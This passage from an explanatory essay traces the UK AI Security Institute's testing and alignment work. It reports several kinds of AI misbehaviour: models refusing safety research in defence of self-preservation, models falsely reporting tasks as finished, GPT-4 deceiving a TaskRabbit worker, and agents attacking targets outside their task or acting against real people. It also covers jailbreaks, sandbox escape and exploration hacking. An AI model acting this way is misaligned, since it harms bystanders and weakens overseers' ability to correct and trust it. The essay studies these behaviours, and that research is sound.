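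Uplift studies are designed like medical trials. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean that slightly more than half of the model group did, not 4.7 times as many people. A feasible plan is also easier to produce than a successful experiment, though AISI reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks too. University scientists had run controlled trials long before AI companies existed, so the institute did not need a developer's staff to show it how.

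Most of the institute's early cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, a standard exercise in computer security. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and a model that reports the text must have found a way in. In April 2024 models solved challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. They did about as well on the institute's private challenges as on public ones, which suggested that they had not simply memorised solutions. By late 2025 the best models could complete half of the tasks that call for less than a year's professional experience, up from under 9% two years earlier. The institute had also begun to use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps.

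OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's hacking abilities before the Taskforce existed, so a developer used cyber tests first. But the capture-the-flag format comes from the security profession, and the Taskforce chose a security firm, Trail of Bits, as its partner on cyber risks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the firm's work, had once worked at OpenAI, so the Taskforce gained some of a developer's experience through a contractor, who would not appear in a list of the institute's staff.

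Safeguard testing is closer to what developers did themselves. Testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests. By December 2025 the institute had found one for every system it had tested. Because whether a system could be broken no longer distinguished between systems, the institute measured how much expert time it took to break each one. For two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other.

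Developers tested their own safeguards before the institute existed. The institute's testing still depends on their cooperation, because they provide access and receive the results, but its expertise need not come from them. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who simulate attacks), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He told The New York Times that his team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

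### Autonomous replication, from ARC Evals to RepliBench

The fifth method is the agent evaluation, which the institute uses to test for autonomous replication. These tests have an unusually clear history that begins with two developers' models. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. Kinniment, Sato and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, worked at ARC Evals, which was then the evaluations team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and is now an independent nonprofit, METR.

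ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR's update on that work is dated 17 March 2023. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. It said that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. Even so, ARC concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

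For their paper, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. A nonprofit developed the method, but at least one co-author, Christiano, had worked for an AI developer.

In September 2023, before Leung joined, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its partnership with ARC Evals and cited the nonprofit's earlier tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The subject therefore reached the institute through a contractor, and Leung's arrival is not needed to explain why it was on the February 2024 list.

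The institute's April 2024 tests included autonomous systems. Models were still weak in this area. In late 2023 the best had completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. In the May 2024 report accompanying the results, the institute was "particularly interested" in how agents might help malicious people, for instance by carrying out a cybercrime from start to finish, and replication was not yet the main reason for interest in agents.

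In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, its own, much larger test of replication. The staff used a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering technique that works backwards from a failure to the events that would have to happen first. They concluded that to replicate, a model would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. They divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks. The *RepliBench* paper gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. Where possible, the staff simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment systems.

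A low score on RepliBench is more informative than a high one. If a model cannot do one of the tasks necessary for replication, it probably cannot replicate, and a developer could use that result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A model that can do every task separately might still be unable to do them in sequence undetected.

The institute tested seven models, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Every model failed the bank-style identity check. Some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation, so a low score did not always mean a model lacked the ability.

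The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 families over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Since then the institute has published tests of abilities and behaviour close to replication. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of the closed environment where testers run it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers what a model does without being asked. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and had other language models simulate everything around it. GPT-6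 Astra attacked targets outside its task at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models did. The researchers had switched off the filters designed to block such activity, so an ordinary user would not see the same rate. This test is much closer to the alignment evaluations of the 2023 paper than anything on the February 2024 list.

Shevlane and colleagues had warned that the tests could do harm, and that a badly run replication test might, in the extreme, end in real replication. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a less severe accident of this kind at the institute. Agents in a cyber test had internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people. The institute disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October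 it could resume most of its evaluations, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### What the institute built for others

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It handles tasks that every tester would otherwise have to code from scratch, such as sending prompts, giving the model tools, running multi-turn conversations and having another model grade the answers. Two laboratories that test the same model with different software can get different scores for reasons unrelated to the model, and sharing a program removes some of these discrepancies. The institute built RepliBench on Inspect, and in November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests.

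Its work on elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of a model, is also useful to developers because a company that makes little effort of this kind will underestimate what its model can do. Institute staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model for cyber tasks: its instructions, its tools and the way it organised long jobs. The score rose by almost 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The improved version also needed only about 13% of the text-processing budget to reach a 25% success rate. A public tester has less reason to stop this work early because it has no product to release.

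In July 2026 AISI reported on a team that attacks the monitoring systems AI companies use internally. By then the institute was testing the companies' precautions as well as their models.

The institute continued to borrow methods from nonprofit research, as it had with the replication tests. METR had devised a way to express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The institute applied this to its cyber tests and found in December 2025 that the length was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 it found that the pace had increased.

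Most of this happened while Leung was chief technology officer, and managing it was part of her job. Publication did not noticeably slow after August 2025, when she began spending part of her time in Downing Street, so the work evidently did not need her full attention.

### Whether developers captured the agenda

The Lords committee warned of regulatory capture, which in its usual sense hardly applies to the UK institute because the institute has no favourable rules to give. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a more relevant form, in which an industry or another interest group dominates intellectually or ideologically. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not be corrupt. The charge against the institute would be that Leung and others learned at AI companies which risks matter, and then tested for those.

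*Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that policymakers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, links capture to the order in which governments address risks. It describes current AI safety priorities as based on corporate-led initiatives and technical research. The extreme-risks paper fits that description, since 13 of its 21 authors worked for three developers.

The paper's omissions support the charge better than its contents do. Security officials would have wanted tests for cyberattack and biological weapons anyway. But the paper set aside structural risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies, which could result from the developers' commercial success. The reason was fair, since testing a model reveals little about such risks. Still, an institute that mainly tests models will tend to neglect them too, even if none of its staff feels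 any loyalty to a company.

The institute departed from the paper by giving societal impacts their own heading, and by December 2025 it was studying emotional dependence on AI, which is close to one of the concerns raised in *Brainrot*.

The usual reply is that nobody else knew how to run the tests. In 2023 Hogarth's department had one researcher with frontier experience, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves described the system of outside evaluators as under-developed. Without people who had worked with the newest models, the government would have had to leave companies "marking their own homework", as the Taskforce warned. This is a good reply for replication tests and attacks on the latest safeguards, where experience was concentrated in the companies and a few groups they had given access. It is weaker for question sets, controlled trials and capture-the-flag challenges, which scientists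 and security professionals outside the companies already knew how to run.

The reply also explains only why the institute needed such people, not whether they brought assumptions with them. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. The institute had to hire from the industry because of those same conditions, so the charge and the reply could both be correct.

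A stronger objection to the charge is that the developers' view of risk may not have started with them. Allan Dafoe, who is named last on the extreme-risks paper, founded GovAI and, as GovAI notes, later moved to Google DeepMind. Leung went from GovAI to OpenAI. At least some of these ideas probably passed from an Oxford research centre to the companies before they reached the government. A critic could still call this capture by a special interest group, the researchers and funders concerned with catastrophic risk, but then Leung's years at Oxford would be better evidence than her years at OpenAI.

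The institute's findings have often been awkward for developers, as the jailbreaks show, but it was slow to say whose models it had tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the first results identified the five models only by the names of colours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to compare developers, so readers could not learn whose safeguards had lasted 10 minutes and whose had lasted seven hours. The institute's dependence on voluntary access could explain this without any appeal to the beliefs of former company employees, since a company that expected public embarrassment might refuse access. By 2026 the institute was naming models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in its reports on cyber abilities.

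*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics teams inside technology companies, predicts that where regulation is too vague, officials will defer to standards that industry offers. Britain's voluntary arrangements with developers are even vaguer. In October 2026 the institute set out which technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed and how it would work with industry on them. If it asks for burdensome practices that companies would not have adopted anyway, that will be better evidence against industry capture than anything in its staff's career histories.

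## Geoffrey Irving and the UK institute's work on alignment

Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. Like Leung, he had worked at OpenAI, but his field was alignment research, which the institute's February 2024 test list had largely left out. He had been publishing on one alignment method, called debate, since 2018. By May 2025 the institute had an Alignment Team, whose first subject was debate. His influence is therefore easier to trace than Leung's, though he was far from the only person there who worried about loss of control.

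### Irving's years at AI companies

Irving had worked on AI and machine learning for ten years when he joined the institute. He had worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Resolution, the nonprofit he now leads, says he played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Resolution also says he led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, so he had helped make AI more powerful as well as safer. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits often outweighed that risk, but found it uncomfortable to live with that argument day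 to day.

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Hardly anyone can check a proof thousands of pages long, and a model trained on people's ratings might learn to write proofs that merely look right. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such tasks scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed solution.

### How debate works

Irving is known for debate, a method he set out with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. They came upon it while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's idea of having a person break a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Christiano later sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

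Two AI agents, which can be copies of the same model, see a question and each commit to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave more true, useful information. That agent wins and the other loses, and training rewards winning. The judge can be much weaker than the agents, because each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

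One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 100. The answer is 25, but the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. One agent, Alice, says 26. The other, Bob, disputes this, so Alice has to say how many of her primes are below 50 and how many are 50 or above. The true figures are 15 and 10, so she must inflate one to reach 26, and she says 15 and 11. Bob points to the upper half. Alice now claims 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob points to the second range, which has only 4. If Alice keeps hiding her extra prime at the top of the range, after seven splits she is left claiming that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to point to. Doubling the range adds only one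 split, so a judge could settle a count up to a billion after about 30 splits.

Few questions divide this neatly. In a more everyday example from the paper, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument instead of every argument about both places. If the agents are good enough, they will have picked the line that determines the answer.

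The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Work usually counts as practical if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the theoretical version of debate, a polynomial-time procedure H replaces the human judge. H takes the question q and the agents' statements and returns true or false. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent offers an answer x for H to check, H can settle whether there exists an x that makes H(q, x) true, which covers the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, H can settle whether there exists an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every".

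When the number of rounds may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. So if both agents play perfectly, a judge who can do only simple checks can get correct answers to problems too hard for the judge to solve or even verify alone.

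Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. They also ran one small experiment without human participants. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. After six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. When given six random pixels instead, the classifier identified the digit only 59.4% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the programs could reveal only real pixels, while agents debating in words can lie.

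### Where debate can fail

The judge is an obvious weak point, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe (belief bias), and an agent trained to win might learn to exploit this. Irving and colleagues suggested remedies such as a majority vote of judges or training people to judge better, but left open whether humans are good enough judges. The concern persists in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

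An honest agent might also need too much computation. The 2018 argument assumed that the agent could simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is impractical, and that the system was deterministic. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. Their rules also cover systems that behave partly at random. All three were at DeepMind, and the paper came out a month before Irving took the job at the institute.

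A harder problem is called obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting game, Bob can always find the false half because he can count as well as Alice. On a harder question, Alice might quickly produce a long argument with a flaw somewhere in its many steps, and Bob would need exponential time to refute it. UK AISI's Alignment Team acknowledged in the research agenda it published in May 2025 that, because of this problem, theory predicts that debate will not reliably make agents honest.

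The team hoped that a new version, prover-estimator debate, would get around this by changing which agent has to break a claim into parts. It works only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that a small error in one part doesn't overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the new version in 2025, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites it among the earlier work on the method. Irving therefore continued his own research on debate at the institute, with the same co-authors as before.

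### From evaluations to safety cases

Irving helped define his own job. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, since the institute already had evaluations covered. Someone answered, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He recalls that when he started in April 2024, most of the technical work was still testing for dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, which fits the list the institute had published in February.

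Irving spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. For a weak model, such a case can rest on low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. That argument fails once models are capable enough. The developer then has to argue either that it would catch a misbehaving model in time or that the model has no tendency to misbehave. He set out to map the possible arguments at each level of capability.

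The institute formed a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving joined and later split it into several teams. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he attributed the split to differences between risks. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model for biology and have put safeguards in place, which the institute can attack. Experts disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible. When the institute began research on AI control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, no developer had such defences, so the researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to monitor their models in this way. Irving considered alignment "subtler still".

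Irving's role also changed. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases and 20% on broader questions, from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, the split was 20% on alignment and 80% on advising most of the institute's research teams. He also had some influence on policy. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments for the AI summit in Seoul.

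Irving wrote both accounts partly to recruit people, and he invites readers to apply in each. This gave him a reason to describe the institute as a place where researchers choose their own subjects. But he had no obvious reason to misreport the order of events, and the published test list supports his account of what came first.

### The Alignment Team's agenda

The Alignment Team's agenda starts from the view that no known technical measure will reliably control AI systems more capable than people. The team proposed to take a promising method, sketch a safety case as if the method worked, and see which parts of the argument were missing. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, team member Pfau said that debate was the worked example and that researchers could substitute another method and find many of the same gaps.

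The team decided to begin with honesty because a deceptive AI system can hide what people need to know to stay safe, and people could ask an honest one whether a plan would do harm. For evidence, the team wanted something between testing, which cannot cover every situation, and a complete mathematical proof that a model is safe, which is probably out of reach. It chose what it called asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will produce a certain property if it has enough resources, such as training time and good human judgments. Experiments would then have to show that a real model had come close to the proven result.

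Buhl (2025) and colleagues from the institute applied this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument that the agent is safe depends on four claims, and the agenda and Pfau's talk describe problems that could undermine each one.

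| Claim in the safety case | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Exploration hacking: the agent avoids trying certain strategies in training, so training never reinforces them |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | Obfuscated arguments, or human judges who make predictable mistakes |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Tasks that differ from those in training |
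| The setting can tolerate some errors | An agent that chooses which answers to get wrong |

The last problem would remain even with a successful proof, because the proof would guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If those failures were random, a company could reduce the danger by averaging over many answers, but a capable agent might lie only in the few answers that matter most.

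In the agenda, the team conceded that it was far from able to complete a safety case of this kind. It saw the gaps as useful because many were problems that complexity theorists, game theorists or cognitive scientists could work on without previous experience in alignment. The team estimated that there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists, so it planned to pay some newcomers to start working on them.

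### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, opened in the summer of 2025. It offered researchers up to £1 million each, as well as computing power. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among the fund's first backers. At the launch, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to DIGIT.

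The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project's website says the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Resolution later put the fund at £30 million.

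OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the February total, while the institute was testing OpenAI's models. The grants fund outside research, so the money did not pay the institute's testers, and alignment research is useful to anyone who builds AI. Still, a company that funds a fifth of a public programme has more influence with the programme's managers than one that only grants access to a model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI influenced the choice of projects.

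### Testing models for sabotage

The institute also began to test whether current models sabotage safety research, the danger that Buhl's sketch was meant to address. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks it could do badly without being noticed, such as writing data to train a model to be less inclined to preserve itself. Another AI model played the users and simulated the computer systems.

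The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged every case they sampled to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes on the grounds that a model's wish to preserve itself was valid. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format text for the study. Such refusals are much less dangerous than sabotage because they are open, but they could still obstruct safety research.

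The result is only partly reassuring, because a model might sabotage work only when confident that nobody would catch it, and these models sometimes said they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so about half as often. The researchers could not see GPT-5's reasoning, so the lack of such remarks from it is hard to interpret.

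### Irving's departure and what the institute kept

In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving the institute and returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. With researchers from the institute and from Timaeus, an alignment research group, he founded a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the founding to June. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the Alignment Team were among the founders, and Resolution said more researchers from the team would follow but did not say how many.

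Resolution's research plan is similar to the Alignment Team's, but on a larger scale. It combines experiments with theory, including work on debate and asymptotic guarantees, and relies heavily on AI systems to speed up the research. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company, partly because they thought safety research inside companies had narrowed to too few approaches. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved too hard, and wrote, "We might need to yell". Clark welcomed that independence in *Import AI 461*, although he is a co-founder of Anthropic.

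The money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant. The grant is larger than the UK institute's annual budget, so the organisation its chief scientist left for could also afford to hire more of his former colleagues.

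Irving seems to have left on good terms. He called the institute his favourite job so far and stayed on as an adviser. He also wrote that he had been wrong, when he left DeepMind, to think most safety research belonged inside AI companies. He had not given up on alignment. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, recorded a public debate that August between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI. When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI was beyond current human institutions, Irving signalled strong disagreement.

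The institute continued at least two kinds of alignment work, testing how models behave and funding research through the Alignment Project. Souly and colleagues planned to extend their tests to other kinds of sabotage and more areas of research, and the institute later tested whether GPT-6 Astra attacks targets nobody asked it to attack. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a second funding round in summer 2026. It covers both control (stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt) and alignment (designing systems that do not attempt them). The institute's own theoretical work is more likely to have suffered, because Irving and Pfau, who had been doing it, both left.

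### Irving's influence and the other causes

The institute's founding paper named loss of control five months before Irving started, so he cannot have introduced the subject there. Krueger, Christiano and the alignment organisations among the Taskforce's partners had also already been concerned with it. AI control was not new to the institute either, because Redwood Research had supplied an experiment on it for the Bletchley summit.

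Progress in AI models explains much of why the institute ran the sabotage study. Nobody needed to test whether AI research assistants would sabotage their work until companies had such assistants. The agenda noted that, by late 2024, Google said AI was writing about a quarter of its new code. Developers were also worried about sabotage. Souly and colleagues cited Anthropic's earlier research on it as part of the reason for their tests, which they built on Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released. The study's five authors include Xander Davies, the head of the institute's red team, but not Irving, and the institute might well have run a study like this without him.

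Without Irving, the institute's alignment work would have been much less likely to start with debate. The method had been published six years before he arrived, the new version was partly his work, and few governments would otherwise have asked complexity theorists to help make AI safe. Pfau and others on the team shared these interests, so he did not have to persuade everyone, but as research director and then chief scientist he was well placed to hire people who shared them. Ministers probably did not suggest the idea. The agenda appeared three months after the government renamed the institute to stress security, and although the team described its subject as a risk to "safety and security", proofs about honest debaters were a poor fit with that emphasis.

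Irving promoted the Alignment Project and his team ran it, but it could not have grown as it did without ministers' approval and money from companies and philanthropies. His colleagues' interests are easier to see in the list of research topics it offered applicants. The list gave far more detail on some fields than on others, mostly because the fund's staff and their collaborators had worked in those fields, as the fund explained.

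## Rumman Chowdhury, Chris Summerfield and the study of social harms

When Irving arrived, the UK institute already had several specialists in loss of control but far fewer in harm to individuals and society. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* states that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of new models. The institute then made two senior appointments in this field: Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, in October 2023, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in February 2024. Between those dates, bias and discrimination dropped off the institute's testing list, which raises the question of whether the change of personnel was responsible.

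### Chowdhury's brief appointment

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Chowdhury's recruitment on 30 October 2023. She was chief executive and co-founder of Humane Intelligence, and had helped lead a very large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference that year. Her team at Twitter was called META, for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. *Rumman Chowdhury*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was a fellow, also lists a 2023 article in which she called for global oversight of AI.

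At such an event, members of the public try to make AI models misbehave. They may find failures that a small team of specialists would not think to look for. But they choose what to attack, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would run into the same failures.

The Taskforce wanted Chowdhury to work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society. Fourteen weeks later, Hogarth announced that they had agreed to collaborate in other ways, "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". He gave no other reason, and Chowdhury does not seem to have published her own account. Hogarth thanked her for support and advice and did not mention a particular test.

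### Summerfield's training

In the same report, Hogarth announced Summerfield as a research director who would lead the work on societal impacts. Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

Researchers in his field are used to running experiments on people. To test whether a chatbot changes political opinions, for example, they could ask people for their opinions twice, with some randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot in between and others to a control group that does not. People may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, but those reasons should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups shows the chatbot's effect.

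Detecting small effects also requires large samples. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale typically differ from the average by 30 points. With 100 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the groups' averages, enough to hide a real effect of 2 points. With 5,000 in each group, the typical chance gap would be about 0.6 points.

The institute's uplift studies also used control groups, so Summerfield did not introduce them there. After he arrived, the institute began to publish research on how AI affects people's opinions and preferences. Its first blog post under the heading "Human Influence", from September 2024, was about whether people want AI to be more human-like.

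### The persuasion experiments

The largest of these projects was a set of three experiments on what makes a chatbot good at changing people's minds about politics, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Five of the paper's ten authors, including Summerfield, worked at the institute.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most of them then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers used 707 positions, balanced between left and right, and randomly varied the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it had information about the person. Participants could stop after two exchanges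 and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If people who had talked to a model averaged 60 and the control group averaged 50, the effect would be 10 points. Many people could move a little without crossing the midpoint, so a 10-point effect would not mean that one person in ten had changed sides. The paper reports 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

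The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The experiments also showed which changes to a model made it more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
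| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose the replies of open-source models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone without access to the most advanced models could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. The small effect of personal information is evidence against a common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person.

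Models persuaded people best when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more errors. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that makes many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

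Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, called the persuasiveness of these models a good thing. It is better for people to respond to evidence than to flattery, but in the combinations of model and instructions that persuaded people most, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, and few participants could have checked 22 claims during one conversation.

The main limitation is that the researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, voters might not spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. The researchers also relied on participants' reported opinions and did not check whether they behaved differently. And because the models were instructed to persuade, the results show what they can do when told to, but not whether they try to influence people unprompted. AISI acknowledged that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for large-scale malicious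 persuasion.

Later experiments addressed some of these limits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them produced no clear improvement.

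The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the new limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is better evidence that the quantity of information matters than the earlier link between claims and persuasion, because the researchers changed the quantity directly. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so it influenced what people did as well as their answers on a questionnaire.

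Summerfield helped conceive the 2025 study and was one of its two senior authors, but others on the team also knew how to do this research. Two co-authors, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, had published an experiment on AI and political microtargeting in 2024. David Rand, the other senior author, had co-written a study in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The founding paper had already listed persuasion as a subject for testing before Summerfield joined. His appointment probably made it easier for the institute to work with these researchers. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the Taskforce had helped set up, provided computing power.

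### *Lessons from a Chimp*

In July 2025, Summerfield and 11 colleagues at the institute applied the standards of experimental psychology to research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The ape research seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of jumbled, repeated requests for an orange. Terrace's results led funders to withdraw from the field.

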